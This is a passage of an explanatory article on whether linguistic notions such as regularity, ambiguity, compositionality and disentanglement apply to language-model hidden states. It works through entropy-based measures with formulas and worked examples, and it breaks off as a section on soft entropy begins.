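# Whether linguistic and cognitive standards for a good representation apply to the internal states of language models

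## Representations in language and in language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict words. It turns each word into a long list of numbers, then changes those numbers step by step to reach a prediction. Linguists and cognitive scientists who study human language expect a good representation to map forms predictably to meanings, keep different things distinct, and let context vary a word's meaning in an orderly way. It is an open question whether those standards also fit the numbers inside a language model. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) measured several of these properties in small transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and concluded that intuitions from linguistics and cognitive science "may meaningfully transfer". If they do, researchers could judge a model by how orderly its internal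 states are as well as by its answers.

The word "bank" has unrelated meanings in "We followed the river and rested on the bank" and "We counted the money and took it to the bank". English speakers easily tell the two apart. A language model starts from the same word in both cases and, somewhere in its processing, has to arrive at different predictions about what comes next.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

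A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token's vector into a new one of the same length. According to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, and each vector in the original transformer had 512 numbers.

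A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, so "bank" has a series of hidden states in each sentence, one at each layer. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured the angle between the two states of an ambiguous word at every layer of models with 12, 28 and 64 layers.

Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that every "bank" enters the model as the same vector, apart from the information about its position. If the vectors for the river "bank" and the money "bank" are clearly apart ten layers later, the rest of the sentence must have caused the difference.

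Attention is the step that brings in the rest of the sentence. In a simplified version, the layer compares the vector for "bank" with the vectors of the tokens before it and scores each for similarity. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, sums the vectors in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the vector for "bank", which now includes some of the vector for "river". Real models run several such comparisons in parallel, and they first pass the vectors through transformations learned in training, so the scores measure similarity in some respect that helped prediction. A small network then processes the updated vector. The next layer repeats the procedure on vectors that already contain some context.

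Most models that generate text work from left to right, so each hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". A reader who finishes the sentence can tell whether "it" is the chicken or the road. A left-to-right model's hidden state for "it" is the same in both, because the sentences differ only after that word. This is also why the clue in the two "bank" sentences above comes before "bank". Encoders such as BERT use the text on both sides of a token. This difference matters when researchers compare models, so Marques and colleagues warn that a left-to-right model may separate a word's meanings poorly just because the word tends to come early in the sentence.

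Calling a hidden state a representation means, at a minimum, that its numbers carry information about something else, such as whether "bank" in a sentence refers to a riverbank or a financial institution. Researchers disagree about whether the model must also use that information for the state to count as a representation.

### Language as a mapping

A language also maps objects, concepts and events to the words and phrases that refer to them. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) traces this view to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. Treating language as a mapping lets us ask how orderly that mapping is.

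Regularity is the predictable part of a language. English speakers use "dog" for the same animal in the park, at the vet and in a novel, so someone who has learned the word can use it anywhere. Variation is the part that changes with the situation. The same animal may be a pup, a mutt or a canine. Variation lets speakers convey more, but too much of it would make a language useless for describing anything new. Conklin imagines a language with a different word for a dog depending on what it has in its mouth. Its speakers could pick one dog out of a group very efficiently, but they would have no word for a dog carrying something new to them, such as a smartphone.

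Regularity and variation concern the forms that express one meaning, whereas ambiguity occurs when one form has several meanings. Linguists call this homonymy when the meanings are unrelated, as with a river bank and a savings bank. They call it polysemy when the meanings are related, as with "mouse", where the computer device was named after the animal, or "school", which can mean a building or an institution. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) notes that polysemy is much more common than homonymy and that most words are polysemous to some degree.

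The border between homonymy and polysemy is not sharp. One test asks whether the two meanings share a historical origin, and another asks whether people find them conceptually related. The tests can disagree, since people sometimes see no connection between meanings that share an origin. *RAW-C* (2021), a collection of 115 ambiguous English words in context, classifies 38 as homonyms and 74 as polysemes. For the other three, neither of the dictionaries used for the classification distinguished the two meanings. Anyone who tests whether a model keeps a word's senses apart has to rely on a judgement about what those senses are.

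Compositionality means that the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same parts, combined differently. Compositionality is why people understand sentences they have never encountered, such as "At the airport I smiled myself an upgrade", which Conklin borrows from the linguist Adele Goldberg. A language can be compositional without being perfectly regular. A fully regular English would form the past tense of "go" as "goed", with one piece for the action and another for the tense. English uses "went" instead, but "went" combines with other words as readily as "walked" does.

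Conklin and Smith apply this vocabulary to the transformer, but they change what is mapped to what. In a language, meanings are mapped to forms. In their analysis of the transformer, words in sentences are mapped to vectors (hidden states), so words take the role of meanings and vectors take the role of forms. Variation in the model therefore means that one word has several hidden states, whereas in English it means that one meaning has several words. "Bank" is a homonym in English, but if a model gives its two senses two distinct groups of hidden states, that counts as variation. Homonymy in the model occurs when two different words have hidden states in the same region.

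Conklin says explicitly that language serves as a well-understood example for comparison, and that the comparison does not commit anyone to the view that the network contains symbols. The comparison also does not require hidden states to be a language.

### Two meanings of disentanglement

"Disentanglement" has two meanings in this literature, and arguments often shift between them. Conklin and Smith use it to describe how well a model's hidden states separate labels. A label is any category that a researcher assigns to a token: the word itself, its part of speech, or the pair of words it belongs to. Disentanglement is high when the hidden states for one label occupy their own region and low when they overlap with the states for other labels.

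Machine-learning researchers usually mean something else, here called factor disentanglement. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) observe that data arise from many interacting sources, or factors. A photograph of a chair, for example, depends on the chair's shape, its colour and the lighting. They want a network to learn vectors that separate these factors while discarding as little information as practical. In a stricter version, each factor has its own position in the vector, so changing the lighting changes only one number. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that no definition is widely accepted, and objects that the usual ones assume the factors are independent, which is seldom true of real data.

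A model can keep words distinct without using a separate number for each feature of the words, and the reverse is also possible. If a model places "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs" in four tight clusters at arbitrary points, the words are perfectly separated, but no single number in the vector tracks whether a word is singular or plural. Another model might use vectors of just two numbers, one for singular or plural and one for living or lifeless. In that model, "cat" and "dog" would have the same vector.

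The scores also differ. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating learned representations, classifies the separation of clusters as "clusterability". Its disentanglement scores measure how closely single dimensions match single factors. One of them compares the dimension that carries the most information about a factor with the dimension that carries the second most. Much of what Conklin and Smith call disentanglement would therefore be closer to clusterability in this framework.

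Even Conklin's thesis uses "entanglement" in two senses. In its chapter on invented languages, the word means that two roles, such as subject and verb, share the same part of a signal. The English example is "went", which fuses the action with the tense. In the next chapter, the word means that labels overlap in vector space. The practical danger is using evidence about one sense to support a claim about the other. If an experiment shows that networks generalise better when each factor has its own dimension, it does not follow that they generalise better when word clusters stay apart.

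### Three criteria and how to quantify them

The linguistic standards become testable as three expectations about hidden states:

- Word senses cluster. The states of "bank" from sentences about money lie closer to one another than to those from sentences about rivers.
- Contexts are separable. This is finer than sense: "bank" after "savings" and "bank" after "central" are both financial, and their states should still form distinct groups.
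- Forms map regularly to meanings. Words and grammatical categories have dependable counterparts among the hidden states, so that knowing the word, or its part of speech, narrows down where its state will be.

Psychologists have relied on something like the clustering criterion for years. According to *Shades of meaning* (2023), leading psychological theories of ambiguity assume a particular geometry for homonyms and polysemes without evidence of how it might arise.

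The criteria can also conflict. If the word "bank" always produced the same hidden state, its senses could not form separate clusters. A regularity score therefore means little until the label, such as the word or its sense, is specified. A shared word form also still affects the network's activity when the meanings differ. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found in nine models that this activity overlaps more for one word used in two senses than for two words that share a sense.

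Two ideas from information theory make such expectations measurable. The first, entropy, measures how spread out a set of outcomes is. Conklin compares the text of *King Lear* with a document of the same length that repeats only "king" and "lear". The play has far higher entropy because its next word is much harder to guess from the word frequencies alone. This entropy depends on word frequencies and not on meaning, so shuffling the words of the play would leave it unchanged. Hidden states have high entropy when they spread evenly over the available space and low entropy when they bunch together.

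Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a small library of works by Shakespeare, Christopher Marlowe and Raymond Carver, knowing the author reduces uncertainty about the words, and it does so most for Carver. As Conklin acknowledges, this may be because of Carver's style, or only because the other works are four centuries older. Regularity is based on the same idea, with word labels in place of authors and hidden states in place of word choice. It measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the state. The result likewise depends on which texts the researcher gives the model.

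### What "transfer" could mean

The claim that linguistic intuitions transfer to transformers has at least three readings, and they need different evidence.

On the descriptive reading, the criteria are true of the hidden states. The states of "bank" measurably fall into groups by sense. This grouping could still be a by-product of training that has no effect on what the model does.

The predictive reading includes the further claim that models with more of the relevant structure perform better. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 47 language models. Such a correlation would be useful even if nobody could explain it, but it would not show that the structure improves performance, since another factor, such as more training data, might improve both.

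On the causal reading, the criteria identify something the model uses. A successful measurement cannot establish this, because a researcher may be able to extract information from a hidden state that plays no part in the model's output. Testing it requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes a hidden state or a neuron (one of the network's individual units) and observes the effect on the output. Scott and colleagues use activation patching, which copies the hidden state of a word from one sentence into another at the same layer and lets the remaining layers run. If giving the river "bank" the state of the money "bank" shifts the model's predictions towards deposits and loans, the state affects those predictions. Ait Hou and Hwa use ablation, which replaces the activity of selected neurons with its average to remove what those neurons contributed to the particular sentence.

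The causal reading does not imply the predictive one. If every model separated the senses of "bank" equally well and relied on that separation, a comparison across models would find no relation between separation and performance, because the models would not differ in how well they separated the senses.

Similar distinctions arise in work on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in vector space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) set out three versions of it: that the examples of a concept share a subspace, that a simple classifier can read the concept off, and that adding a vector can change it. They argue that any such claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, they discuss a network trained on records of the board game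 Othello. Simple classifiers predicted from the network's hidden states whether a disc was black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Conklin and Smith's measures also depend on labels, so a low score may mean that the hidden states lack structure, or only that the researcher has chosen categories the model does not use.

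## Arguments for and against borrowing standards from linguistics

Few people have any intuition about vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes hidden states hard to judge. Conklin proposes to understand them by comparison with a mapping that scientists already know well. The argument, from the opening chapter of the thesis, has five steps:

1. A language and a trained network are both mappings.
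2. People learn a language from a finite sample of sentences, and training fits a network to a finite sample of text. Both mappings have to work for cases outside the sample.
3. Much of the structure of language comes from general constraints on learning and communication, and not from a faculty that only humans have.
4. Researchers know more about what makes a language learnable, expressive and able to cover new cases than about what does so for a network.
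5. It is therefore reasonable to look inside networks for the structures that do this work in language.

The conclusion only recommends a place to look. Measurement still has to establish whether the structures are there and whether they help.

The argument depends most on the claim about general constraints. If an innate language faculty produced the order in human languages, there would be little reason to expect similar order in a network without one. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition believe in such a faculty, so the claim is disputed within linguistics.

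The claim about new cases would fail if language models were look-up tables that stored inputs with matching outputs. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that they are not, at least not always. One piece of evidence comes from the network trained on Othello games. When researchers retrained it on records that lacked a quarter of the game tree, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games. In another experiment, a language model saw sixty colour codes with their names and then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. It did about as well when the researchers systematically rotated the codes, which changed every pairing of code and name but kept the relations between colours.

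### Whether vectors can have parts

An older objection, if correct, would defeat the argument at its first step. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the structure of neural networks prevents them from composing representations. Fodor had already argued that human thought works on symbols, which combine as words do in a sentence. A network has only continuous vectors, and it is not obvious how a vector could contain "dog" and "cat" as parts while also recording which one chased the other.

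Paul Smolensky answered in 1990 with a way to build such vectors. His method gives a vector to each role in the sentence as well as to each word. It makes "dog" the subject by multiplying every number in the "dog" vector by every number in the "subject" vector. It does the same for "cat" and "object", then adds the results. If "dog" is (2, 1), "cat" is (1, 3), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), "The dog chased the cat" gives a grid with (2, 1) in its first column and (1, 3) in its second. "The cat chased the dog" gives the same columns in reverse order. With less convenient role vectors, both words spread over the same numbers, but a further multiplication still recovers each word exactly, as long as neither role vector is a multiple of the other.

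Smolensky's construction shows that vectors can hold compositional structure without loss, but researchers still argue about whether training produces such vectors. Many take a model's failures on unfamiliar combinations of words as evidence that it is not compositional. Conklin objects that the same models succeed on tens of thousands of new sentences that resemble the training data, and that nobody has explained how they could do so without composition. Conklin treats composition as either present or absent and regularity as a matter of degree, and so considers it more useful to ask how predictably the parts combine.

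Approximate matching might explain some of that success. Yetman describes an imaginary translator that sorts English words by their pairs of letters. When given the unfamiliar word "kitty", it returns the French *chaton* because "kitty" shares enough letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman points out that even this system relies on stored features of its input. Still, it handles a new word without using the meanings of the word's parts.

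### Pressures on languages and on networks

Some evidence that general pressures shape language comes from experiments in which people pass on an invented one. In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught participants random labels for 27 coloured moving shapes, using each participant's answers to teach the next. According to *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), the 27 labels fell to between two and five within ten generations, which made the language very easy to learn but nearly useless. In another version, before passing the language on, the experimenters removed any label that covered several objects. Those languages kept about 16 labels on average and developed separate parts for colour, shape and motion.

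Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, separated the two pressures in a simulation. Their languages have only four meanings and four possible forms. If the meanings are red and blue circles and squares, three of the 256 possible languages look like this:

| Meaning | Degenerate | Holistic | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
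| red circle | aa | aa | aa |
| red square | aa | ba | ab |
| blue circle | aa | ab | ba |
| blue square | aa | bb | bb |

The simulated learners start with a preference for languages with short descriptions, which favours the degenerate language. The model can also make speakers avoid ambiguity by multiplying a form's weight by (1/*a*)^γ, where *a* is the number of meanings the form fits in the current context. Ambiguity has no effect when γ is 0, but when γ is 3, a form that fits two meanings has an eighth of its normal weight.

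Degenerate languages took over when new learners arrived in every generation and there was no penalty for ambiguity (γ = 0). When the same pair of speakers kept talking to each other with a penalty (γ = 3), their original holistic language survived because nobody new had to learn it. Compositional languages dominated only when there were both new learners and a penalty for ambiguity. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) reports the same trade-off from simulations and laboratory experiments.

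One result of the simulation matters for hidden states: even in a language of four words, whether the language counts as holistic depends on where the researcher expects to find structure. The "holistic" language in the table is perfectly orderly if the first letter stands for shape and the second for colour. It counts as holistic only because Smith and colleagues required colour, the first feature, to appear in the first letter.

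Next-word prediction puts pressure on a model to distinguish meanings, a clear counterpart to the pressure on a speaker. If a model gave the river "bank" and the money "bank" the same hidden state, it would predict the next word less accurately, and training would push the states apart. But training does not reward a distinction that never improves a prediction. Unlike a human listener, the later layers that receive a hidden state train together with the layers that produce it, so they can adapt to a code that would look disorderly to any outsider.

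The pressure for a code to be easy to learn is harder to find in language models. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, review simulations in which networks invent a code to describe objects to each other. By default the networks used long messages for everything, because long messages are easier to tell apart and nothing penalised their length. People give common things shorter names, but the networks did so only after researchers added a penalty for length. Compositional codes appeared inconsistently, and the most reliable remedy was to reset the networks' parameters from time to time, so that the reset networks had to learn the code again. Ordinary language models are trained without these resets.

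A single network may still favour simple patterns. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) discusses such a bias towards monotone quantifiers. "Most" is monotone because "most dogs bark loudly" implies "most dogs bark", whereas "an even number of" allows no such inference in either direction. In a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, small networks learned from one another over 300 generations, and under some settings monotone quantifiers evolved from random starting points. Passing the quantifiers on magnified the individual networks' bias. One training run is like one generation, which is a reason to expect a weaker tendency towards order in a network than in a language that people have learned and passed on for thousands of years.

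In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) passed text through successive generations of language models. They had models with 7 billion parameters write 50,000 passages, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, and repeated this ten times. Their compositionality score measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical forms. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score did not fall in this way when another model kept only the best 70 per cent of the passages, judged by tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from them. Keeping a random 70 per cent did not prevent the fall.

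The rise and fall resembles what happens to human languages under pressure to simplify but not to communicate. But the filter is a loose substitute for communication, since choosing well-written text might preserve its structure for other reasons. Another limitation is that Guo and colleagues scored the models' text, which might be structured differently from their hidden states.

A simpler explanation for any order in a language model is that it learned from human text, which is already orderly. Galke and Raviv attribute most of the similarities found between people and language models to this. If this explanation is correct, hidden states could still be regular, but the similarities would no longer be evidence that common pressures produce common structures, which is the more interesting part of Conklin's argument.

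### Regularity without a memory limit

Linguists often attribute regularity to the limits of human memory. People can recall only so many rare forms, so a learner who hears several variants tends to drop the uncommon ones. A model with billions of parameters can store much more and might keep them all. Regularity would then compensate for a memory limit that large models do not have.

The theory that limited capacity produces regularity is easier to test in networks than in people, because a researcher can choose a network's size. Across the experiments in the thesis, Conklin found that reducing capacity nearly always made some part of the system more regular, as the theory predicts. Size had a more complicated effect on hidden states. In larger models, the hidden state was harder to predict from a word alone but much easier to predict from the word and its context, and it was this contextual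 regularity that predicted performance. Conklin and Smith's larger transformers also compressed more than their smaller ones, so a model does not necessarily use extra capacity to store more variants.

Another reply is that no training set contains every sentence, so even a model with an enormous memory needs regularities to handle new ones. This is a good reason to think regularity would be useful to a large model, but a weaker reason to think training will produce it. Limited memory forces people to regularise whether or not doing so helps them, and a large model may not face this pressure.

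### Which linguistics to borrow from

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) argues that linguistic theory has mostly been a hindrance. Borchmann says that critics who claim language models lack "deep structure" or "grounding" are applying criteria from the contestable theories of Saussure and Chomsky. Borchmann prefers the theory of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write and regarded frequency of use as its main organising principle. For Mańczak, a rule is a frequent pattern and an exception is a rare one, with no sharp line between them.

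Borchmann does not discuss measures of regularity, but the objection is relevant because Conklin adopts Saussure's view of language as a mapping. It weakens Conklin's account only to a limited extent, since Conklin treats regularity as a matter of degree and bases it on probabilities, which a follower of Mańczak could accept.

One of Mańczak's examples suggests a correction to standards that reward regularity everywhere. Everyday use wore the Latin verb *ambulare*, "to walk", down to the French *aller*, but in a rare equestrian sense it kept the more regular form *ambler*. Very frequent words are often irregular, as with English "went". A model that treats common words as special cases would therefore resemble a normal human language, but it would score lower under such standards.

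Linguists also disagree about how much language people store as whole units. On one view, speakers build regular expressions from abstract parts. Usage-based linguists such as Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg hold that people also store frequent words and phrases whole, even when these are predictable from their parts. The two views imply different ideals for a hidden state. On the first, the state for the verb "walk" should be the sum of a component for "walk" and a component for "verb", while on the second it should also contain a component specific to the combination.

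Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the remainder. For each word they averaged the hidden states of its noun uses and, separately, those of its verb uses. They then split each average into four parts:

M(*i*, *c*) = μ + α(*i*) + β(*c*) + γ(*i*, *c*)

Here μ is the average over all words and classes, α is what a word such as "walk" has in both classes, β is what all verbs share, and γ is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the simulation above.) If the noun and verb states of every word differed by the same vector, γ would be zero.

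They applied the method to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. The shares below leave out differences between individual contexts, which made up 56 to 72 per cent of the variation in the hidden states.

| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word (α) | 66–85% | 83–90% |
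| Class (β) | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Word in class (γ) | 10–24% | 5–9% |

Houghton and colleagues found both abstract parts, the word and class components. These lay almost at right angles, so removing the class direction left more than 99 per cent of the word component intact. They also found a remainder, which was nearly absent before the first layer, grew with depth, and overlapped with the other components far more than chance would predict. The remainder also contained information about class. After the researchers removed the direction that all verbs share, a simple classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy in the largest model of each family, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

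They trained small networks on invented languages, in 37,800 runs, to find out where the remainder comes from. Some of these languages were purely additive, with nothing specific to any combination of word and class. On these, networks with a nonlinear step still developed a tiny remainder, detectable in 45 per cent of runs, against the 5 per cent expected by chance. When a language did contain word-specific structure, wider networks represented more of it. This supports the idea that limited capacity removes such detail, as limited memory may do in people.

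The title is fair as a description, since the hidden states contain both kinds of information. The result is weaker as support for the usage-based theory, which links storing a word whole to its frequency, because the decomposition does not separate frequent words from rare ones. Some of the remainder may also be ordinary ambiguity, because a word can change its meaning between noun and verb, as "bear" does. A noun's meaning hardly changes between subject and object, and the remainder was smaller for that distinction. The evidence covers only these two grammatical distinctions in English.

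Linguistics therefore offers no single ideal for researchers to apply to a model. What counts as regularity also depends on the label they choose. The part of the model's internal state specific to "walk" counts as variation under the label "verb" but as regularity under the label "walk as a verb".

### The charge of anthropocentrism

Any standard from linguistics is also a human standard. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's solution cannot be general if it differs from the human one. They give the example of a network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method. If the method works for any numbers, the network can add. A network that relied on a list of memorised sums could not handle new ones.

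Their subject is what models can do, but the warning also extends to hidden states. A model whose word clusters overlap may have another reliable way to distinguish the words. Its low disentanglement score would then show a difference from the linguistic ideal, not a defect.

The bias can also come from overestimating people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the habit of excusing human mistakes as slips while counting a model's mistakes as incompetence. Expecting perfect regularity from a network would show the same bias, because no human language is perfectly regular. A fair comparison would use real languages, including their homonyms and irregular verbs.

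Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, since those are the ones we know. They want researchers to use these abilities as a guide for the search, and to revise the guide as they learn how models work. Conklin's argument is compatible with this, provided that researchers would give up the linguistic ideal if measurements contradicted it. For example, if models with irregular hidden states performed very well, that would be a reason to drop regularity as a standard.

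A model can have good internal structure and still perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf describe small transformers that learned a general procedure for clock arithmetic but did badly on new problems because memorised answers still interfered with it. A defender of the linguistic standards could use such interference to explain away almost any failure, unless they said in advance what kind of interference to expect.

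### When a hidden state represents something

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation. Philosophers usually require more, though they disagree about how much. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that, if carrying information is enough for representation, no special barrier prevents language models from representing the world.

According to Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if later layers normally use some internal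 state to identify verbs, and that state wrongly marked "waltzes" as a verb here.

Yetman also requires information and a causal role, but drops the possibility of error as a condition. Someone who holds a good map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time, but the map still represents the city. Whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map helps explain many journeys, and a state that represents "verb" should likewise help explain behaviour across many tasks.

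In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish research on what information a state carries, research on whether its format makes that information usable, and research on whether the system uses it. They do not favor one kind over the others, as each suits different questions. Disentanglement is a common example of a usable format, although it is still unclear how it would improve performance.

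Conklin's regularity is a form of mutual information, so a high score meets the condition about information that Harding and Yetman share, but it does not show whether their conditions about use are met.

The disagreement also affects how to read a low score. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the ways that matter to the operations performed on it. The hidden states of "dog" might differ between sentences along dimensions that have no effect on later layers. A measure of the whole vector would include those differences, so it could give a low score even if the differences that do affect later layers were perfectly regular.

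## How regularity, variation and disentanglement are measured

Entropy is easy to compute for a text because words repeat and can be counted. Hidden states almost never repeat, since two vectors of 128 decimal numbers will differ somewhere even if the model processes them the same way. Conklin and Smith therefore round the numbers before counting, because otherwise each state would appear exactly once.

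### From vectors to counts

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on every sentence in a dataset and collect the hidden state of every token.
2. Take one dimension, meaning one position in the vector. Find the lowest and highest values that any state has there, and cut the range between them into bins of equal width.
3. Count what share of the states falls into each bin, and compute the entropy of those shares.
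4. Do the same for every other dimension and average the results.

As a formula:

H(Y) = (1/D) Σ_d Σ_n −p(d, n) log p(d, n)

Y is the collection of all hidden states, D is the number of dimensions, and p(d, n) is the share of states whose value on dimension d falls into bin n. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. It is 0 if all the states fall into a single bin on each dimension, 1 if they divide evenly between two bins, and 2 if they divide evenly among four. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of bins gives a score between 0 and 1.

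Rounding makes a hidden state resemble a written word, with one letter per dimension and the bins as the alphabet.

Entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low because some bins stay empty by chance. Conklin and Smith add a standard correction, (K − 1)/2n in natural-logarithm units, where K is the number of occupied bins and n is the number of states. The worked examples below don't include it.

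### The four measures

The first measure, information, is H(Y). The dataset stays the same throughout training, so Conklin and Smith interpret a fall in information as compression.

Variation is the same entropy computed for one label at a time, with the bins unchanged, and then averaged over the L labels:

Variation = (1/L) Σ H(Y | label)

The word "bank" would contribute 0 if it had the same hidden state in every sentence, and H(Y) if its states were as scattered as those of all words together.

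Regularity is the drop in entropy that comes from knowing the label:

Regularity = (1/L) Σ [H(Y) − H(Y | label)]

Since H(Y) is the same for every label, regularity is information minus variation. If variation falls while information stays constant, regularity must rise by the same amount, so the rise is not a separate finding.

Both averages count every label equally, however rare it is. Standard mutual information weights labels by their frequency, which can make a large difference. Suppose one word makes up 98 per cent of the tokens and always falls into the first of two bins, while another makes up 2 per cent and falls into each bin half the time. The mutual information between word and bin is 0.06 bits. The regularity formula gives −0.42 bits, as if knowing the word made its bin harder to guess. In their later work Conklin and colleagues use the weighted form:

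I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | x)

Z stands for the hidden states, and P(x) is the frequency of label x. They also recomputed their main training results with the unweighted average and found the same overall course, so the weighting does not explain those results.

Disentanglement compares the states of one label with the states of all the other labels pooled together. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap:

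Disentanglement = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P is the distribution of one label's states over the bins, Q is the distribution of all the others, and M is the average of P and Q. If P and Q are identical, mixing them adds no spread, so the divergence is 0. The divergence grows as P and Q differ more, because M becomes more spread out compared with P and Q. In Conklin's library example, the word frequencies of Shakespeare and Marlowe have a divergence of 0.53, and those of Shakespeare and Carver have a divergence of 0.58.

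### Regular but entangled

The same states can score quite differently on regularity and disentanglement. For example, four equally common words could be represented in one dimension with two bins, where words A and B always fall into the first bin and C and D into the second.

Half of all states are in each bin, so information is 1 bit. Each word always lands in the same bin, so variation is 0 and regularity is 1 bit, the most that two bins allow. But nobody could tell A from B by looking at the states. Disentanglement registers this:

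| | First bin | Second bin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (P) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D together (Q) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.918 |
| Average (M) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.918 |

A's disentanglement is 0.918 − ½ × 0 − ½ × 0.918 = 0.459. The other three words have the same score by symmetry. In linguistic terms, the code is perfectly regular and full of homonyms.

Disentanglement can also be at its maximum when regularity is not. Suppose there are two words, A and B, and four bins, with A spread evenly over the first two bins and B over the last two. The words never overlap, so disentanglement is 1. Regularity is only 1 bit out of a maximum of 2, because knowing the word still leaves two possible bins.

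Pooling all the other labels saves computing time because it avoids comparing every pair of words, but it makes the measure less sensitive to overlap between two words when the vocabulary is large. Suppose A and B still share a bin while 99 other words lie elsewhere. A's disentanglement rises to 0.96, although A and B are as indistinguishable as before. The average can therefore be high even when a fair number of pairs are merged, and a linguist studying ambiguity or near-synonyms may be interested in exactly those pairs.

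Averaging over dimensions also lowers the scores. If a model with 128 dimensions separates two equally common words perfectly on one dimension and not at all on the others, regularity is 1/128 bits, or about 0.008 bits. A later layer could still easily distinguish the words using that one dimension. Small scores therefore do not show that words are hard to distinguish, though they are still useful for comparing models of the same size.

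### Dependence on the axes

Conklin and Smith treat each dimension separately, which they acknowledge limits their ability to track patterns across dimensions. A second example shows how much information this can miss. Word A has hidden states at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and word B has hidden states at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The four states are equally common, and each axis is divided into three bins.

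On each axis, half of A's states are at −1 and half are at 1, and B's states are split the same way. Knowing the word therefore doesn't help predict either number alone, and regularity is 0. But the two numbers together always identify the word, because their signs match for A and differ for B.

Now rotate the whole picture by 45 degrees. A's states move to (−1.41, 0) and (1.41, 0), and B's to (0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41). On the first axis A now occupies the two outer bins and B the middle one, and on the second axis it is the other way round. The distances between the states have not changed at all, but every score has:

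| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Variation | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Regularity | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Disentanglement | 0 | 1 |

Conklin and Smith call their estimator "invariant to linear transformations", which is true of rescaling but not of rotation. In their example, states spread evenly between −2 and 2 score the same as states spread evenly between −10 and 10. This holds even if each axis has its own scale, because the bins stretch with the data. Rotating the states, however, can change their scores. It would not change the true mutual information, which, as *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out, stays the same under any smooth, reversible transformation.

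This matters because the next layer of a network can often undo a rotation. If that layer starts by multiplying the state by a matrix, a suitably changed matrix will give identical output. Two networks could therefore behave identically and have opposite regularity scores, although averaging over many dimensions and several training runs makes such a complete reversal unlikely in practice. A rotation can hide structure from measurements of the separate axes, but it can't make two words with identical distributions of states look different. So, given enough data, a high score is good evidence of structure, while a low score may only mean that the structure isn't aligned with the axes.

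Binning all the dimensions jointly, so that each combination of bins is a cell, gives 1 bit of regularity both before and after the rotation in the example. But 128 dimensions with three bins each would produce about 10^61 cells. Besides the memory this would need, nearly every state would be alone in its cell. Each occurrence of a word would then look unique, and the entropy would depend only on the sample size.

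### Soft entropy

Conklin later replaced the bins with a method called soft entropy, partly to capture patterns across dimensions and partly to save memory. Binning with 50 bins needs about 50 times the memory of the hidden states themselves, which is impractical for a model with 64 layers and 5,120 dimensions. The new method works as follows:

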